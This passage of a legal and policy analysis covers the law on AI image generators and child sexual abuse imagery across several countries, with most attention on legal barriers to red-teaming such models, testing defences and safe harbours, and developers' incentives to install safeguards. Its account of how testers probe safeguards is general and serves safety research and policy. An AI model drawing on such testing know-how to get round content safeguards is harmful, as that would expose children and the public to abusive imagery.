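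Moderators therefore have to judge a model by its name, description, sample pictures, user comments and any outside reports. This should catch generators whose makers advertise them openly. It works poorly for a file with an innocent description or a model of fictional adult characters who look very young.

A host that cannot tell whether a file is lawful has good reason to remove it, because keeping it might be a crime and deleting it usually does the host no harm. Hosts will therefore remove some lawful models. The Digital Services Act requires hosts to give the uploader reasons for a removal, and online platforms above a certain size must also offer a way to complain. Section 46B gives the uploader no such rights.

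## Legal room for safety testing and research

The most direct way to test an image model's safeguards is to ask it for an unlawful image, which can be a crime if the model complies. A refusal shows only that the model refused that particular request. A good motive usually makes no difference, so a developer trying to fix a weakness may commit the same prohibited act as an offender trying to exploit it.

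Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister who took the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* through the House of Lords, acknowledged in November 2025 that testers "could be liable to prosecution if they create illegal images during testing" (Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*). Charities face the same obstacle. IWF analysts found images of confirmed abuse victims on chatbot pages but could not check whether the chatbots had generated them, because testing this was outside the charity's "current legal remit" (Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF Response to DSIT Consultation* (2026)).

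### Testing without making the image

In red teaming, testers imitate someone who wants to misuse a system. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI*, guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, advises testers to copy the real behaviour of bad actors "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". Testers often cannot legally copy that behaviour when it involves abuse images, so they rely on substitutes. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls these substitutes "indirect and imperfect methods".

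| Indirect test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Send requests to the filter that screens text, without generating a picture | Whether the filter recognises those requests | What the model would produce if a request got through |
| Check whether the model can depict children and, separately, adult nudity | Whether it has the ingredients of an unlawful image | How readily it combines them |
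| Test the model on a lawful combination of concepts | Whether it can combine things it rarely saw together in training | Whether the result carries over to unlawful images |
| Compare the training data with lists of known abuse images | Whether known images are present | Whether the model can produce new ones |

The second test relies on a model's ability to combine concepts it learned separately, which is called compositionality. Removing one of those concepts from the training data may not prevent this. In Mithani (2025), *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles describes preliminary results from a model whose developers had automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children. The model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses. About 6% of the data remained,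 so the experiment doesn't show whether complete removal would work.

Developers need direct tests even if they assume that a model with both ingredients can produce unlawful images and install every available safeguard. Without tests, they would not know whether those safeguards work or whether an update has weakened them. An engineer who replaces one filter with another, for example, needs to know which of them lets more unlawful images through.

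Working through an authorised partner solves only part of this problem. Engineers at the child-protection charity Thorn build detection software but are not allowed to hold abuse material, so when a model performs badly they have to wait for feedback from organisations that are. David Rust-Smith, one of the engineers, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red teaming if it could, but avoids it because nobody is sure which parts are legally risky.

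### The defences Britain already had

British law already excuses some people who handle child abuse images, but the defences are poorly suited to safety testing. Having a legitimate reason is a defence to possessing an indecent image of a child but not to making one, and a tester who succeeds in getting a model to generate such an image has made one.

In *Atkins v DPP* (2000), a university lecturer argued that he had collected indecent images for academic purposes, but the magistrate rejected his defence. The High Court accepted that research could be a legitimate reason for possession, but said that courts could be sceptical of such claims and should ask whether the accused was a genuine researcher who had no alternative to possessing the material.

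The 1978 Act has a separate defence for making an image, which requires the accused to prove that making it was necessary to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept that making the image was necessary, particularly if indirect tests were available.

The new offence on purpose-built generators has a looser version of this defence. Under section 46B, anyone, not only the police, can rely on it if they acted "for the purposes of" preventing, detecting or investigating crime. It might protect a researcher who retrains an open-weight model to test whether its safeguards survive, which could otherwise be the offence of adapting a generator. But the defence doesn't cover any image the researcher then makes with the model, which falls under the stricter rule in the 1978 Act.

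### Britain's technology testing defence

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to remove this uncertainty. It allows the Secretary of State, in practice the Home Secretary or the Technology Secretary, to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. The Act itself does not provide the defence or authorise any testers.

The regulations can protect two kinds of testing. One is investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology for creating prohibited material, as a charity might do with a suspicious model file. The other is checking whether a technology can be used to create such material, which the developer of a general-purpose model needs to know. The regulations can also cover activities "in connection with" a test, which could include storing the results or showing them to a colleague.

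The UK government's original clause covered only testing for child abuse images. In November 2025 it proposed a wider clause that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The minister told the opposition in a letter that the wider clause would also cover tests for other child abuse risks, such as whether an AI system gives advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Crime and Policing Bill*).

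The Secretary of State can attach conditions to an authorisation, and can vary, suspend or withdraw it. Testers may have to pay fees, but only to recover the government's costs. The regulations may also make it an offence to breach the conditions, punishable by a fine at most. In the UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, the Home Office said it might need such offences for a narrow group of "authorised, but non-compliant, testers".

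Section 111 allows the regulations either to make the defence depend on full compliance with the conditions, or to punish small breaches separately and leave the defence intact. The choice between them will matter a great deal to anyone deciding whether to apply, because under the first approach a tester who stored a file on the wrong server could lose the defence and face an ordinary charge of making an indecent image.

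Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but Parliament has no say over who receives an authorisation. The Home Office justified this by saying that individual authorisations are essentially a contractual or regulatory process and that new testers might need approval quickly. It also confirmed that ministers could authorise officials in their own departments.

The power to make regulations has been in force since 29 June 2026, but ministers do not appear to have used it by early December. Section 111 protects nobody until they do. The preparations take time because, as the UK Government announced in *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a group of experts is to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing. Repeatedly viewing this material can harm researchers even if every child in it is invented.

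### Offences missing from the list

Regulations under section 111 can provide a defence only to the offences listed in section 112. On 25 August 2026, the list for England and Wales covered most of the offences that a tester might commit, but not all of them:

| Offence in England and Wales | On the list? |
|---|---|
| Making, sharing or possessing indecent photographs or pseudo-photographs of children | Yes |
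| Possessing prohibited images of children | Yes |
| Making, possessing or supplying a generator of child abuse images | Yes |
| Possessing a guide to abusing children or making abuse images | Yes |
| Possessing extreme pornography | Yes |
| Possessing or publishing images of strangulation or suffocation | Yes |
| Making, requesting or sharing intimate images of adults without consent | Yes |
| Making or supplying a generator of intimate images (section 66I) | No |
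| Possessing or publishing images of sex between relatives (section 106) | No |
| Possessing or publishing images of sexual activity with someone under 16, real or pretended (section 107) | No |

Section 66I of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, in force since 29 June, concerns tools that make fake intimate images of real people. It does not punish possession, so a tester may examine someone else's "nudify" app. But a tester who adapts a model to test whether it can become such an app, or who passes the adapted model to another laboratory, might commit the offence. The accused can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to prevent anyone from using the tool without the consent of the person depicted. A careful laboratory that used only consenting adult volunteers should be able to prove that.

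For images that depict no real person, the pornography offences missing from the testing regulations matter more. Suppose an authorised tester obtains a photorealistic picture of a young adult, with a caption that gives her age as 15. Once section 107 is in force, possessing the picture and caption could be an offence for which the regulations provide no defence. The tester would have to rely on the ordinary defence of having a legitimate reason. That defence would probably succeed, and prosecutions need the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions, but authorisation was meant to spare testers such arguments.

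The omissions may be oversights. The Home Office wanted a power to amend the list partly in case later legislation "inadvertently" failed to update it, and ministers can use that power to add all three offences.

### The American proposal for a safe harbour

US federal law has neither a testing defence nor a procedure for obtaining permission. *Anderegg* offers a company little help, because it protected only possession at home, not production. A developer could argue that a test image has serious scientific value and is therefore not obscene. But under *Miller* the material itself must have that value, and a court might find that only the experiment did.

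No prosecutor appears to have charged a company over good-faith testing, but the possibility discourages companies from doing it. Researchers at Stanford, including Riana Pfefferkorn, found that legal risk was hindering red teaming for abuse images at mainstream AI companies, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", while offenders don't limit themselves in this way. Few companies discuss the subject publicly, so it is hard to measure how much testing the law prevents.

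Pfefferkorn's preferred solution is a short, narrowly drafted federal statute that protects companies when they test their own models for this purpose. She has also considered several measures that would not need Congress:

- The Justice Department could publish a letter promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. It adopted a similar policy for computer security researchers in 2022.
- The president could issue an executive order.
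- Individual companies could make private agreements with the department.

A later administration could withdraw the letter or revoke the order, and private agreements would be impractical for a large number of companies. None of these measures would bind state prosecutors, which is a growing problem. More than half of the state laws on AI-generated or computer-edited abuse material that existed in August 2025 dated from 2024 or 2025, according to research cited in OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026).

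Mithani reports that Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its law on possessing abuse material. The exemption gives no protection against federal charges, so a company that complies with the state law could still commit a federal crime.

OpenAI wants states to protect good-faith safety research and red teaming, and wants clear federal protection for tests that generate images. It says a safe harbour should not shield "negligent, reckless, or unlawful conduct". The exclusion for unlawful conduct needs careful drafting, because the safe harbour is meant to protect conduct that would otherwise be unlawful. OpenAI also wants states to make clear that typing a request for abuse images is a criminal attempt even if the model refuses. Without a safe harbour, that change could expose testers to prosecution even when their requests fail.

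In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, Pfefferkorn called in the New York Times for immediate congressional hearings on a safe harbour (Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*). No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to create one. She told Mithani that some people in Congress see the idea as a favour to large technology companies that deserve punishment. A safe harbour would also help only companies that want to test their models. The blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, on Pixel Envy, agrees that the law should change but questions whether xAI has much interest in making its model safer.

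### Australia, the European Union and Japan

Australia's Criminal Code has a public-benefit defence to its main federal offences on abuse material. It protects conduct that helps to enforce the law, monitor compliance, investigate breaches or administer justice, provided it goes no further than the public benefit requires. Scientific, medical and educational research also qualifies, but only with a minister's written approval. The accused must point to some evidence for the defence, and the prosecutor then has to disprove it.

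The part about monitoring compliance may help developers, who could argue that a direct test monitors their own compliance with the testing requirement in Australia's online safety standard. A court might not agree, because the standard does not say that a company must generate unlawful images, and indirect tests might satisfy it. An academic studying a company's model would find this argument harder to make and would probably need the minister's approval. State offences have their own defences, and in New South Wales research needs the attorney general's written approval.

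EU law largely leaves national governments to decide when safety testing and research are lawful. The 2011 directive requires them to punish conduct only if it is "without right", and its recitals allow a defence for material that has a medical, scientific or similar purpose. Member states have used this freedom differently. German law, for example, exempts people who possess abuse material solely to carry out lawful official or professional duties. This exemption may protect a company's safety team more easily than an academic who chose the project. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues count researchers among the providers who can face criminal liability for releasing a model. A German academic may therefore have good reason to test a model thoroughly before publishing it, but still be unsure which tests are lawful.

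The Commission's 2024 proposal for the recast directive would protect organisations that work against child sexual abuse in the public interest and have authorisation from national authorities. This protection suits hotlines such as the IWF better than commercial developers. It is unclear whether the text agreed in June 2026 includes an exception for testing AI. The question matters more now that the EU's ban on inadequately protected image generators applies, because providers need evidence that their safeguards work.

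Testers in Japan have the fewest difficulties with images of invented children, because making and keeping such images is lawful. They can also show an obscene test image to a few colleagues without "distributing" it under Article 175. If a test unexpectedly reproduces a real child, the tester does not commit the possession offence, because that offence requires the purpose of satisfying sexual curiosity. The child pornography law also requires the authorities not to restrict academic research unjustifiably. But supplying an image of a real child to someone else is an offence whatever the purpose, even if a tester is only sending it to a colleague for a second opinion.

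| System | May a tester deliberately make a photorealistic abuse image of an invented child? | Who decides in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Only with an uncertain crime-prevention defence, until ministers make testing regulations | Nobody yet; later, the Secretary of State |
| United States | Not safely, if the image is obscene | Nobody |
| European Union | Depends on national law | Varies |
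| Japan | Yes | No permission needed |
| Australia | Possibly, under the public-benefit defence | A minister, for research |

A company with offices in several countries has to comply with the law in each one. A British authorisation would not protect an American developer that ran the test on a server in California, so the developer might have to keep the model, the testers and the results in Britain.

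### Permission in advance or a defence of good faith

The UK has chosen to approve testers before they start. The alternative is a general defence for anyone who acted in good faith and took proper precautions. The main objection is that offenders would use it. Someone caught with thousands of synthetic images could say he was testing a model, and investigators would have to show that he was not.

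This fear is reasonable, but it applies to only some kinds of defence. Pfefferkorn would limit the protection to a company's employees and contractors, which would exclude people acting alone at home. A legislature could also require testers to record their plan in advance, use a secure computer, share nothing and delete the images on a fixed date. An offender could hardly invent those records after being arrested. *Atkins* suggests that courts can reject a false claim of research even under a much vaguer rule.

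Advance approval gives testers more legal certainty before they run a test. It also lets the government check who they are and inspect their security. However, it leaves officials to decide who may look for faults. AISI expects the UK to authorise "a small number of organisations", such as developers and charities. Academics will help to design the conditions, but it is unclear whether any will be authorised to test. If only developers and a few charities can test, the public will depend heavily on companies' own accounts of their products. Any fee might also be too high for a university department, even if a large developer could easily afford it.

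Independent researchers also need the cooperation of the companies they study. Most AI companies' terms forbid requests for prohibited material, so a researcher could lose their account even over a lawful test. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that companies promise to protect good-faith researchers who examine their models. Such a promise would help researchers test for bias or dangerous advice, but it could not prevent prosecution over an illegal image.

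Supporters of a broader defence have made little progress in Britain. During the debates on the 2026 Act, members of the House of Lords proposed a statutory defence for computer security researchers but withdrew it at committee stage (CyberUp Campaign, *CMA Amendments to Crime and Policing Bill withdrawn at Committee Stage*). BILETA (2026), an association of law and technology academics, has since asked the government for safe harbours for people who red-team high-risk models.

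Licensing and a legal defence could also work together. Deliberately generating abuse images is dangerous and rare enough to justify requiring a licence, as long as universities can apply on the same terms as companies. But licensing would not help a researcher who is studying something else, such as how a model depicts families, and unexpectedly receives an unlawful image, because they would not have known they needed a licence. A narrow defence for people who stop, report the result and do not keep the image would protect that researcher, and would be of little use to an offender who wanted to collect such images.

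The NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the testing power but said that testing should be mandatory, according to Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* (2025). Ministers would need to authorise testers before they could realistically require direct tests. Even a thorough test before release would not show how an open-weight model behaves after other people have retrained it, and AISI accepts that checks on the original model cannot fully prevent misuse.

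## How each regime changes a developer's incentives

A penalty encourages safeguards only if the safeguards make the penalty less likely. Economists usually analyse this by imagining a company that cares only about money and treats a possible penalty as one more cost. Such a company pays for a safeguard if

(p₀ − p₁) × F > C

where p₀ is the yearly chance of a penalty without the safeguard, p₁ is the chance with it, F is the size of the penalty, and C is what the safeguard costs each year.

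### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a safeguard costs 2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a 50 million fine from 10% to 2%. Expected fines fall from 5 million a year to 1 million, so the developer saves 4 million by spending 2 million. The safeguard would cost more than it saves if the fine were below 25 million, or if the regulator acted so rarely that the safeguard cut the chance of a fine by less than four percentage points.

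If the law instead punishes only purpose-built generators, the developer of a general-purpose model has perhaps a 0.2% chance of a penalty, which the safeguard might reduce to 0.1%. That saves an expected 50,000 a year, so a developer that responds only to penalties does not buy the safeguard.

The developer also has to estimate how well the safeguard works, which is hard if the law forbids the most direct test. Suppose it thinks the safeguard is equally likely to cut the chance of a fine by eight percentage points, saving 4 million, or by one point, saving 500,000. The average saving is 2.25 million, so the developer buys the safeguard for 2 million and expects to gain 250,000. If it could test first, it would buy the safeguard only if it achieved the larger cut. It would then have an even chance of gaining 2 million or spending nothing on the safeguard, for an average gain of 1 million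 before the cost of the test.

The ban on testing therefore costs this developer 750,000 a year and half the time leaves it with a safeguard that barely works. If the price rose to 2.5 million, the developer would buy nothing without a test, even though the safeguard had an even chance of saving it 4 million.

*Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, points out that developers have no standard dataset for evaluating whether models can produce abuse images, and no public benchmark for the filters meant to stop them.

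Even a lawful test can hurt the developer if it finds a weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that companies worried about liability may suppress the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says this already happens in cyber insurance. The temptation is greatest where guilt depends on what the developer knew. Japan's Supreme Court acquitted the developer of Winny partly because he had no reliable statistics on misuse, which gives other developers a reason not to collect any. A duty to take reasonable precautions removes much of the advantage of not knowing, because a company can breach it by failing to investigate.

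### Five legal systems and five actors

The table below concerns a photorealistic, sexually explicit and legally obscene image of an invented child, under the law as it stood in early December 2026. "Liable" covers regulators' fines as well as criminal convictions. The answers assume that:

- the user makes the image and keeps it at home
- the adapter deliberately turns a model into a purpose-built generator and gives the file to others
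- the developer runs a general-purpose model on its own servers with poor safeguards, but does not want anyone to misuse it
- the host knows that the image is unlawful and leaves it online
- the tester works for a company and generates the image on purpose to check a safeguard, without official permission

| Actor | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Japan | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
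| User | Unsettled | Liable | Liable, unless the country exempts private use | Not liable | Liable |
| Adapter | Unsettled | Unsettled; liable once section 46A is in force | Unsettled until countries apply the recast directive | Not liable | Unsettled |
| Developer | Unsettled | Unsettled | Liable | Unsettled | Liable |
| Host | Liable | Liable | Liable | Unsettled | Liable |
| Tester | Liable | Unsettled | Unsettled | Not liable | Unsettled |

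The law is unsettled for American users because the court in *Anderegg* did not decide whether the government may punish production. A tester at an American company can rely on neither the privacy of the home nor a testing defence.

The United States has the worst combination of risks for a developer among the five, because directly testing a safeguard carries a fairly clear criminal risk, while the risk from leaving a poor safeguard in place is uncertain. A developer that looks only at penalties may therefore decide not to test.

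EU legislators noticed this conflict. The recitals to the EU ban on poorly protected generators list red-teaming and evaluation done to check compliance with the ban among the activities that a "without right" defence can cover. But the defence has to exist in national law, so a developer must still check each country's law before testing there.

### How much a safeguard lowers the risk

Safeguards protect a developer most in the EU, because a general-purpose system breaks the ban only if its safeguards are inadequate. The financial benefit depends heavily on the company's size. Regulators could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €700 million, so a €2 million safeguard would pay for itself even if it reduced the chance of that fine by only 0.3 percentage points. A start-up whose fines are capped at €70,000 could not justify the same safeguard by the fine alone.

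Under Australia's current standard, good controls also save developers the cost of special duties by taking a service out of the "high impact" category. The regulator, eSafety, amended its definition after a consultation to make this clear, according to its *Fact sheet Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024). Pornography generators may still be in the high-impact category, according to eSafety's *Fact sheet registration DIS Standard* (2024).

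Australia has also enacted the duty-of-care bill that the government published in draft in September. The powers to order the removal or blocking of fake-nude apps and websites are already in effect (Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*), but the draft delayed the general duty by a year.

In Britain, developers can reduce their legal risk by changing a product's features instead of adding safeguards. A company that runs an image generator might remove its public gallery to escape the Online Safety Act. That would reduce sharing on the site but leave the model just as able to produce unlawful images. New regulations on AI services could remove this incentive.

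American consumer protection law creates a similar problem, because a company that falsely claims to block sexual images of children can lower its risk either by building a better filter or by promising less. Lawsuits from people who appear in deepfakes give it a better reason to build the filter, and some of the resulting safeguards would also block images that depict no real person. A model that refuses all sexual requests would do this, but a tool that only checks whether a face belongs to a real person would not stop images of invented children.

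Japan gives developers the weakest legal reason to prevent fully synthetic images, because users may lawfully make and keep them.

### When one company's safeguard benefits another

Many image apps run on a model that another company supplies, so the company best placed to install a safeguard may not be the one that gains most from it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supplier that serves several competing firms. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each firm over a fee. Each firm can add its own safety work before competing for customers.

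In this model, accidents cost the firms money but do not directly cost the supplier anything. The supplier gains from a safer AI model only because firms will pay more for it, and bargaining gives the supplier only part of the extra value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs 2 million and is worth 1 million to each of three firms. The industry would gain 1 million, but a supplier that could recover only half of the 3 million would get back 1.5 million, so it would not pay for the safeguard. The firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on their own safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit.

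In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for either the supplier or the firms raises spending, but a very strict one can drive the supplier out of the market. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak rules aimed mainly at the firms could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to how the earlier work modelled costs and bargaining. His model concerns language models and relatively minor failures such as bad advice, so it illustrates how incentives can go wrong but is not evidence about image generators.

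### What the penalty formula leaves out

Penalties deter only people who might be caught and have something to lose. The police may never notice someone who runs an open-weight model offline and shows nobody the results. If they do catch him, he could still go to prison, but he cannot pay more in fines or damages than he owns.

A person or company is "judgment-proof" if they don't have enough assets to pay for the harm they cause. If the developer in the worked example owned only 5 million, the safeguard would save it 400,000 a year instead of 4 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes compulsory insurance as a way to correct this weaker incentive, because a premium based on risk makes the company pay for expected losses in advance. It reports strong evidence from environmental law of the judgment-proof problem. Insurance would probably achieve less for images that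 depict nobody, because there is seldom anyone to claim damages and liability policies do not usually cover criminal fines.

With open-weight models, the developer's legal risk can fall while misuse continues, because the EU ban does not hold it responsible when others substantially retrain its model. Removing a model from one site also leaves copies elsewhere. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how volunteers archived models that Civitai had deleted and linked to copies on Hugging Face. Those models depicted real people, but copies of a model that generates images of invented children would be just as hard to remove.

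Timing also affects the cost of a safeguard. If a developer discovers abuse images in its training data after releasing a model, the most reliable remedy is to retrain from scratch, which Kale and colleagues call prohibitively expensive. Filtering the data beforehand is much cheaper, but at that stage the developer faces only the possibility of complaints or investigations.

A bad reputation can also cost a developer money, because a payment processor can drop it without proving that anyone broke the law. In May 2025 Civitai lost its credit card processor, so users could no longer buy the credits they spent on generating images (404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*).

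Customers, however, can push developers to filter training data less strictly. In November 2022 the British company Stability AI removed much of the adult material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Many users complained that the model had become worse, and within weeks the company released a version trained with a less restrictive filter.

A developer that over-blocks loses some customers, but none of the laws described here penalises it for refusing to make a lawful picture. Because unlawful requests are presumably rare, even an accurate filter can refuse far more lawful requests than unlawful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are unlawful, and its filter catches 99% of the unlawful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones. It stops 99 unlawful requests and refuses about 100,000 lawful ones. Real filters can have the same problem.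 When the company that generated images for Civitai introduced a filter after a press investigation, a Civitai representative predicted that it would "likely falsely block perfectly safe images" (404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*).

Strict rules may also stop small developers and academics from publishing models at all. Legal advice and testing cost a university group about as much as a company with millions of customers, but the group earns little or nothing from the model. In Germany, researchers also face personal legal risk. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* opens with the hypothetical arrest of a researcher who has published a model. Nobody counts the models that researchers decide not to publish, so the size of this effect is unknown.

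### How far each country's rules reach

Developers can offer a model worldwide from one office, so a country's rules have little effect if they bind only local companies. The EU's AI Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act applies directly in all 27 member states, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an explainer from INHOPE, an international network of reporting hotlines. That includes Denmark, which is not bound by the directive on child sexual abuse.

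The tool offence in Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 will apply to a foreign developer only for acts in the UK. The Online Safety Act can apply to foreign services that people in the UK use, but those services may block British visitors instead of complying, which Ofcom says is "their choice".

In July 2026, Ofcom announced that it could take no further action under the Online Safety Act against a foreign suicide forum that had blocked the vast majority of UK users (Ofcom, 2026). Further changes to the forum would have affected users in the rest of the world. But according to Linklaters' *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act*, Ofcom has warned that it can still act if a block is ineffective or the service does not maintain it consistently.

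A strict country can raise standards elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence of this kind the "Brussels effect". It depends on a market too valuable to leave, a regulator able to enforce its rules, and a product that is cheaper to sell in one version than in several. For example, a company that earns 30 million a year in the EU will not leave to avoid a safeguard that costs 2 million. It will apply the safeguard worldwide if a separate European version would cost more than losing some customers elsewhere.

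Safeguards built into a model's training are more likely to spread from one market to others than filters on its output. Training a separate model for each region is expensive, so when a developer filters the training data for one market, customers everywhere use the same weights. But a company can switch an output filter on or off according to the user's location, as X said it would for some kinds of Grok image.

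Companies can easily extend written rules to all their users. eSafety, the Australian regulator, says the terms that Hugging Face tightened after it applied pressure bind all account holders. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face content policy*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, describes the duty to guard against misuse as applying to users generally and before they upload anything. Australia is not an especially large market, but changing the text for everyone took Hugging Face little effort. Neither source reports how often the company enforces the duty or whether uploaders have changed their models.

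### Evidence that law has changed developers' conduct

The law's influence is easiest to see when a company leaves the market soon after a regulator contacts it, as the British nudification company did after eSafety's warning in 2025. Three more services withdrew in mid-2026 after eSafety ordered the operator of one, which had about 50,000 Australian visits a month, to introduce age checks within 14 days (eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia*). eSafety says the seven most widely used nudification services have now withdrawn or taken steps to comply.

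It is less clear that these companies built better safeguards. The British company's services later returned to Australia under new ownership, with age checks. These may keep a schoolboy from making fake nudes of his classmates, but they don't stop an adult from generating sexual images of a child, real or invented.

Ofcom has had similar results. It opened an enforcement programme in September 2026 and contacted 25 high-risk adult and messaging services. Several are adopting a system that recognises intimate images people have reported, and several others have blocked British users (Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*). This system matches known images, so it cannot detect a newly generated image that depicts no real person.

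Companies sometimes leave before a regulator acts. Civitai blocked UK visitors in July 2025, and in its notice it blamed the Online Safety Act's demands on a small team, including risk assessments and personal liability for staff (*Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*). In a longer announcement, which Slashdot reproduced, Civitai estimated that compliance would take hundreds of hours and tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees. These are Civitai's stated reasons, and a company has an obvious interest in blaming the law. Its models remained available outside the UK.

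The operator of one small website made a calculation much like the formula above and reached the opposite decision. He cancelled a planned block on UK visitors because he judged the risk to be low, and would block them only if the regulator threatened him directly (quoted in Willison, 2025). His site did not offer AI models, but small AI developers may reason the same way.

In other cases, companies faced several pressures at once. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, it partly credited new rules in the United States and Europe. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, published by 404 Media, also cites payment companies and 404 Media's own reporting. Civitai lost its card processor that same month, so nobody can tell whether the new laws alone would have led to the ban.

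Legal uncertainty has led at least one large developer to withhold models. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next open-weight image-processing models in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about training on Europeans' personal data, and the models analysed images rather than generating them, so this is not evidence that laws on unlawful images have had the same effect.

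There is even less evidence about training data. Stability AI filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 about two years before Australia's standard for AI generators took effect and four years before the EU ban. LAION cleaned its dataset after the Stanford report, and Amazon scans its data voluntarily. Laws against possessing abuse material probably influenced all three, since they make it dangerous to keep known images, but conscience, publicity and customers' expectations may have influenced them too. Civitai and other AI companies adopted safety principles in 2024, also before most of the duties described here. They may have done so to head off legislation or because they already agreed with the principles.

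The rise in the IWF's count of AI-generated images in the first half of 2026 is weak evidence of whether the new laws work, because many of them were not yet in force.

The EU ban offers a better opportunity to measure a law's effect. Researchers could compare how often the same services refused unlawful requests before and after 2 December 2026, inside and outside the EU. But they would need data from before the ban, which outsiders could not easily have gathered without legal risk. Companies' own logs might supply it, if the companies kept them and were willing to share them.
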